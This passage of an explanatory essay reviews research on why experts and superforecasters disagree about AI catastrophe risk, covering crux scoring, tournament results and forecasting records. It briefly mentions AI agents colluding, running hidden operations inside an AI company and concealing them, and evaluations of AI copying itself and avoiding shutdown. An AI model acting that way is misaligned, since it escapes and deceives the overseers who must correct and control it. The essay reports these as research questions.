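Evidence from later agents should distinguish the two views better than the incident did. If later generations stop colluding, even when nobody seems to be watching, that would be some evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view. Cotra thinks that by about the end of February 2027 the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. Testers could look for that ability in a simulated company. But she also expects future agents to hide their activity better, so if nobody has found such an operation by then, that would not be strong evidence that she was wrong.

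## Where the two camps part when they debate at length

Few people say in advance what would change their minds about AI, or by how much. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to work this out in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree look together for what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The institute published it in March 2024, and a version followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

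### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics came from a tournament the institute ran in 2022, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the first ones, and the institute then searched more widely.

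Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI that took power but left humanity alive and fairly prosperous would not count.

The sceptics began by reading essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The rest of the argument took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when it became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

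The two camps still disagreed at the end of the debate. The median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. That fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited how seriously governments and the public were taking AI after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55%, partly because of futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which the definition of catastrophe excludes.

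One sceptic told an opponent that they had perhaps an even chance of changing their own forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. By the rule of conservation of expected evidence, this meant the current forecast was too low. The sceptic realised this and multiplied it by ten, though the new figure was still only 0.00001%.

### Whether they had understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The simplest is that the two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments. After the 2022 tournament, Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

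That explanation fits the evidence poorly. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics cited the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everybody, and the lack of real examples to support the theory, and the concerned participants gave much the same list when they tried to state the sceptics' case. The sceptics also correctly named the concerned participants' arguments about the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

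The sceptics' summary of the concerned side did leave out one argument, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed. The concerned participants said that survival requires many things to go right, which is the point Soares made against Carlsmith. The omission matters because that argument is about which outcome people should expect by default, and someone who has missed it may think the whole case rests on a long list of unlikely events.

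People can also repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. They call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

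### How to score a crux

The second explanation is that the two groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should be able to find an event before 2030 that would bring their risk estimates closer together. Participants and staff thought of about 250 candidates, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Each participant spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk if it did. The institute calculated what their risk estimate would have to be if it didn't.

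A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. An AI system that killed a hundred thousand people would alarm almost any sceptic, but a sceptic who is nearly sure it won't happen expects to learn almost nothing from waiting to see. The average change in someone's credence is no use as a score, because for a consistent person it is always zero. Rosenberg and colleagues instead used a measure called value of information:

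value of information = c × D(a, p) + (1 − c) × D(b, p)

Here p is the person's present credence in catastrophe, c is the chance they give the crux, a is their credence if it happens, and b is their credence if it doesn't. D measures how far a new credence, q, is from the old one:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The logarithms are base 10. The result is how much the person expects the answer to improve their log score, a standard measure of accuracy that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

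The data that the institute released in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and gave a 15% chance to a question about serious cyberattacks. The attacks would have left her at 3%, so for her the question scores zero. Suppose instead that they would have moved her to 10%. The calculation then goes like this:

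1. If the attacks don't happen, her credence must fall to (3% − 15% × 10%) ÷ 85%, or about 1.8%. Otherwise her two possible future credences wouldn't average 3%.
2. The move from 3% to 10% gives D = 0.1 × log(0.10 ÷ 0.03) + 0.9 × log(0.90 ÷ 0.97), which is about 0.0230.
3. The move from 3% to 1.8% gives a D of about 0.0013.
4. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.15 × 0.0230 + 0.85 × 0.0013, or about 0.0046.

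If an infallible oracle told Eve whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the value of information would be about 0.0585, the most that any question could give her. The crux's value is 7.8% of that maximum, even though resolving it could more than triple her estimate.

By this standard the real cruxes were of a similar quality, but only when each person could choose their own. The most informative question for each individual was worth 9.5% of an oracle to the median sceptic and 5.3% to the median concerned participant. No single question before 2030 did nearly as well for a whole group. These are the median answers to a few of them:

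| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
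| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

The mathematical event has now happened, as a mathematician has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The question covered the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems, and the hypothesis is on both lists. The sceptics had thought such a proof twice as likely as the concerned participants had. Neither group expected it to matter much, and the concerned participants even expected to be slightly less worried afterwards. So by the standards these 22 people set themselves in 2023, the proof does little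 to settle the argument about danger, though it seems to support those who predicted rapid progress.

Economic growth was another surprisingly poor crux. The participants also considered a more dramatic version, in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave that a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. But ten of the 22 said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

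### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a disagreement that would be easy to settle. Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that transformation will happen, so more than 99% of their disagreement should disappear by 2030, when they will know.

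The participants also disagreed about what events would mean. The question that most narrowed their disagreement was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The institute compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and some version of this question was the best crux in 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question came first in seven.

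Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.20%. Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

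If the evaluators find these abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly reacts. If they don't, it shrinks by 3.5 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined Yael's and Blake's estimates of the chance that the evaluators would find the abilities into a single figure of about 22%. They calculated that the pair should expect to end up 21.5 points apart, about 1.2 closer than before. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted the result into points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly, weighted by their probabilities, gives a smaller narrowing of about 1.0 points.

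The expected narrowing is so small because Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall. If her 31.5% probability for the finding is right, her future estimates will average what she thinks now, and since Blake barely moves either way, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, she will probably be reassured, and the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points. The narrowing comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. A question could close most of the gap only if Yael were fairly sure of a result that Blake thinks very unlikely, and if her fear of catastrophe depended heavily on that result. Few questions about the next seven years meet those conditions, because the catastrophe could happen at any time until 2100.

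The same question would remove more of the disagreement between other pairs. For example, it would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic who gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. But the concerned participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed. Others would be somewhat relieved, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. These reactions roughly cancel out, which is why the median in the first table stays at 25%.

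By December 2026 the evidence probably falls short of what the question requires, though METR's cases of escaped agents and the Hugging Face incident come close in some respects. A "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, including surviving attempts to switch them off, in real conditions or a close simulation. Cotra forecast hidden operations by about February 2027, which suggests she didn't think agents could keep one running yet.

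If evaluators reach that conclusion, the median sceptic has promised to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That would be a tenfold increase, though it would barely narrow the gap between the camps in percentage points. Most sceptics said that real demonstrations might persuade them but theory would not, so their response would also be the fairest test of whether they meant it.

### Nearly the same fears, centuries apart

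The third explanation is that the groups expect different things in the longer run, though they agree about more of the future than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of more than half the world's population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant thought there was a 40% chance of at least one of these, and the median sceptic 30%. They expected them at very different times:

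| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The 30% and 40% show less agreement about extinction than they seem to. The question allows more time, but it also counts milder disasters, and a sceptic can fear one of these, such as a surveillance state run with AI, without moving much closer to someone who fears extinction. Counting milder disasters accounts for much of the narrowing. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. The groups were still far apart on whether AI would deliberately wipe out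 humanity by 2100, with the concerned at 12% and the sceptics at about 0.02%.

Still, the two camps disagreed widely about timing. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never. Not all participants thought this displacement would be bad.

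In follow-up interviews, sceptics explained why they expected AI to take more than three centuries to go from outperforming people at nearly all mental work to running the world. They pointed to self-driving cars, where a small number of difficult cases kept humans at the wheel for years. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and thought physical skills mattered for gaining control of resources. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, either because of its cost or by choice, while the concerned participants gave a 4% chance. Several of these reasons are about slow adoption, so they have the same gap as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

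Rosenberg and colleagues trace the long-run disagreement to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. These correspond to premises 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the argument for catastrophe. The two camps mostly agreed that highly capable AI will eventually arrive, although much of the public debate is about that question.

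### Different ideas of good evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups differ about more than AI. Both accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will be gone by 2100. The concerned participants find it more extraordinary that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than they are, because the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

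They also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. Blake told an opponent that "reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned participants thought AI was too unusual for past rates of change to be a good guide, so they relied more on arguments about how AI systems would behave.

A reader of the institute's announcement objected that nobody can call this a difference in worldview without knowing whether the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that the difference might follow from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, but someone who expects a break with it has to explain why in several steps. Both points are good. The institute had no data on how the participants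 reasoned about other subjects, such as climate or war, and lists this as something it would like to study.

The clearest sign of a deeper division is that, among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group found it most informative whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics this meant superforecasters, and for the concerned participants it meant five well-known alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares. If three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

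Rosenberg and colleagues offer an explanation for this that is kinder than tribalism and probably closer to the truth. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would change yours too. You learn less from the next opinion of someone you already think reasons badly. The concerned participants gave the superforecasters at least some weight, which is more than the typical sceptic gave the researchers. But if both groups learn only from people who already agree with them, each can stay wrong for as long as its own members do.

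### Objections to the study

The institute chose its sceptics because they were sceptical. One participant pointed out in the comments that failing to persuade them is therefore much weaker evidence against the case for risk than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. This is correct, and the same applies to the concerned participants. Another commenter replied that the 2022 tournament had not picked superforecasters for their doubts, and that neither side had moved the other there either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports this result. So selection doesn't fully explain the lack of movement, though it partly explains the size of the gap.

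With eleven people in each group, chance could also have determined which questions ranked as the top cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately kept the study small so they could give each person more support and attention. To test how much chance affected the rankings, they repeatedly drew simulated groups of eleven from each real group and ranked the questions again. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The sceptics' ranking was mostly noise below the first few places.

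The unequal effort is harder to interpret. The institute asked for three to ten hours a week, gave the sceptics extra reading, and arranged sessions for them with AI risk experts. Most of the sceptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts, and they met more of their deadlines, which led Rosenberg and colleagues to wonder whether they were more conscientious. The sceptics' refusal to move is more telling because they had ample opportunity to be persuaded, but the imbalance also makes the study a weaker test of whether talking at length with good sceptics would reassure people who are worried about AI.

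A more serious problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to think, their median answer was that this would raise the risk to 37%. When they had an hour, their median was 17%, which was lower than their ordinary estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned participants said new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI. The crux scores are therefore best read as a rough guide to what people think matters, since they poorly predict what people will do in 2030.

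Few people change sides in other adversarial collaborations either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those projects produced new experiments, while the 22 forecasters had little besides each other's opinions, which most of them could have predicted.

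### What a survey and a podcast add

Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk may explain some of the doubt among AI experts in general, without explaining the doubts of people who have studied those arguments. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. The link could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The institute's sceptics, however, had read about instrumental convergence, discussed it and explained it back to their opponents, and they still thought it unproven.

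The two studies give fairly similar accounts of what divides people, though. Field's experts fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Several of the institute's sceptics likewise expected AI to stay more like a tool, and some thought even their own low forecasts were high enough to worry about.

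*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI risk, and sorted their premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly about causes, especially whether a complex system does what its designers intend or develops behaviour that nobody designed. Moral values played little part in this dispute. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and a language model can misread an argument. But three quite different methods point to the same question of whether developers will control the goals their systems end up with.

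### Whether the disagreement is deep

In his 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disputes cannot be settled by argument. Two people can normally settle a question because they share background beliefs and agree about how to check a claim. In a deep disagreement, they disagree about that background itself. Fogelin's examples include abortion, where people may agree on every biological fact and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Stubbornness or anger isn't enough to make a disagreement deep, because a stubborn person may be ignoring evidence that they should accept by their own standards.

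The dispute about AI has some of these features. The participants answered each other's objections for eight weeks and barely changed their views. They disagreed about how far to trust theory, which past cases to compare AI with, and whose judgement counts, and neither side could settle these questions by looking up a fact.

But the two groups also shared much that the opponents in Fogelin's examples do not. Members of both admitted that their preferred way of reasoning sometimes fails. Nearly everyone agreed that an AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown would be bad news, or at least worth knowing about, and nearly everyone expected very capable AI this century. The groups don't seem to value human survival differently. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. Above all, they disagree about whether something will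 happen, and people can learn more about that as AI improves, whereas no discovery in biology will settle the argument about abortion.

"Deep" therefore describes the two groups' starting points better than the dispute as a whole. Their priors and their trust in theory did not come from the arguments they exchanged, and eight weeks of discussion could not replace them. Evidence can still replace them, but slowly, and more slowly for some people than for others. One sceptic, alias Claire, put the risk at 0.0000001% and would need an extraordinary amount of surprising evidence to get anywhere near Riley's 30%.

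Most of the institute's questions resolve in 2030, when the two groups' forecasts for the decade can be compared. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should then trust the more accurate group about 2100. If the less accurate group replies that accuracy about the 2020s is no evidence about extinction, the two sides will have lost one of the few tests they might have shared, and Fogelin's description will fit them better than it does now.

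## What forecasting records show about whom to believe

Most of the 22 forecasters' questions can't be scored until 2030, but some questions from the tournament where the sceptics were recruited already can be. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants forecast everything from AI test scores to human extinction. A little over half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. If the people who do best on the short-term questions also lean one way on the long-term ones, that is some reason to trust their long-term forecasts too.

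### The 2022 tournament

Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments.

Nobody can reward a forecaster for being right about extinction, so the institute used a substitute for dates after 2030. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments as well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

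| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

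For 2100, the experts' median forecast for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth of theirs. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave many survivors. They disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and much less about how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

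The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money on offer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Several explained why in the comments. One said that a written comment thread had never changed his beliefs, and that he had kept wanting to set up calls. Another said he had waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came, and had never felt any connection with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.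 The later adversarial collaboration fixed some of these problems by using video calls and covering a single topic, but its two camps hardly changed their views either, so the format can't be the main reason.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts who stay for months of debating catastrophe with strangers are probably more open to strange ideas than most experts. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believed in 2022.

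Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a bias. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

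Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the five AI experts who ranked highest at this, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence that the best judges are the least worried. Five people is a very small sample, and superforecasters beat experts at the exercise only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

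The results were awkward for risk advocates. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander wrote that the study could have been designed to make him sweat, since it combined experts with people good at probability and gave neither an obvious reason to lie. He lowered his own estimate of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He didn't lower it further partly because Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, reported meeting colleagues who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype and being unable to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. That was a fair reason to discount their forecasts, and three years later Alexander had better evidence for doing so.

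### The first results

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about what AI would be able to do. This is the probability each group had given to the results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
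|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Each row gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 4 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but multiplying them assumes that the results are independent. A general acceleration in AI would raise all four scores at once, so the true combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single row.

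The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. These were climate experts, not AI experts, but the pattern suggests that specialists may simply expect their own technology to advance quickly, which can be mistaken for insight when the technology does.

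Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did worse than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still did not beat the trend rule.

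The institute then compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of risk for the rest of the century, and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

Luck could still have hidden a weak link. If half the variation in people's accuracy scores came from chance, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only about 0.21, which is easy to miss in a sample of this size. Still, neither sceptics nor risk advocates can say that the best forecasters in the tournament were the ones who agreed with them.

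### From near questions to distant ones

Sceptics often cite superforecasters, as Robins did when he gave their estimate a weight of 60%. Superforecasters earned that trust mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. They have now done worse than the specialists on AI questions. The case for deferring to them about AI risk is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, and anyone who doubted the risk because superforecasters did should be less sure.

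A forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves, however, and still be right about whether it will kill people. A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two questions. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, they raised this to 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. So a typical superforecaster who accepts that he was wrong about AI progress, and changes nothing else, should still put the risk at only about a sixth of the experts' figure.

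However, he may have to raise his estimate of the danger. If he underestimated AI because he expects the world to change slowly, that expectation probably lowered this estimate too. AGI in 2030 would also leave much less time to prepare than AGI in 2069, and the survey's question covered both.

If humanity survives the century, that will also do little to show which group forecast better, because of how forecasts are scored. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between a forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If each group's median is scored as one person's forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% on the mathematics Olympiad question scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, a difference of 0.12. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% scores 0.00001 and the experts'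 3% scores 0.0009, a difference of less than 0.001. It would take more than 130 such results to make up for the superforecasters' worse score on the Olympiad question.

The designers anticipated this difficulty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". People also struggle to state tiny probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but this was untested. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains"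 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). A difference between 0.38% and 0.1% may therefore mean very little.

Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Its members belong to the same communities as many risk advocates, so the team's estimate is not independent support for the advocates' view, but it does show that forecasting skill doesn't by itself make people sceptical.

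### The record of the worried

Risk advocates also have a forecasting record. At the end of 2024, 421 people, most of them young AI professionals, took a survey about the year ahead. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI found that the group's forecasts were close on several AI tests. For example, their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Cotra ranked third of the 421.

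The forecasters were less accurate about events outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who thought AI would do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so even within this group, accuracy that year was no guide to whose timeline to believe.

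Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored a wider range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months the most, AI experts did so less, and the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in 2026. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers took it for science fiction. But he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output yet. That result counts in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that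 adoption would lag behind invention.

Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has been less successful at predicting politics than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that most of the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and training runs costing over $100 million. The Scenario also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, which mostly did not happen. *AI 2027* has the same weakness. It predicted that China would merge its leading AI efforts by mid-2026, but they still compete.

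The premises of the argument about AI catastrophe call for different kinds of forecasting skill. Kokotajlo's record is good evidence that he can predict how capable AI will become and how soon. It is poor evidence that he can predict whether governments and companies will respond in time, and no evidence yet that he can predict whether a superintelligence could defeat everyone.

### The expert panel

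The tournament recorded forecasts from a single period. Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

One early result from it was first misreported. The institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cancer cures on its own. In fact, the experts had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, out of three, as the closest to reality when the time came. That estimate can't be turned into a probability of rapid progress, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute changed its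 wording.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, as they should have after being more surprised.

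Superforecasters also used to expect AGI later than experts did, but now expect it about as soon as the experts do, or slightly sooner. The panel defines AGI as a system that does better than nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work and costs at most five times as much. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts gave even odds of it happening by 2050, and the superforecasters by 2047. Without that assumption, the median expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it doesn't pass 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

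Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost at once. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three and a half hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported a model that managed just over three hours.

The next survey asked about danger. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians, and its later work adds those without any assumption:

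| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

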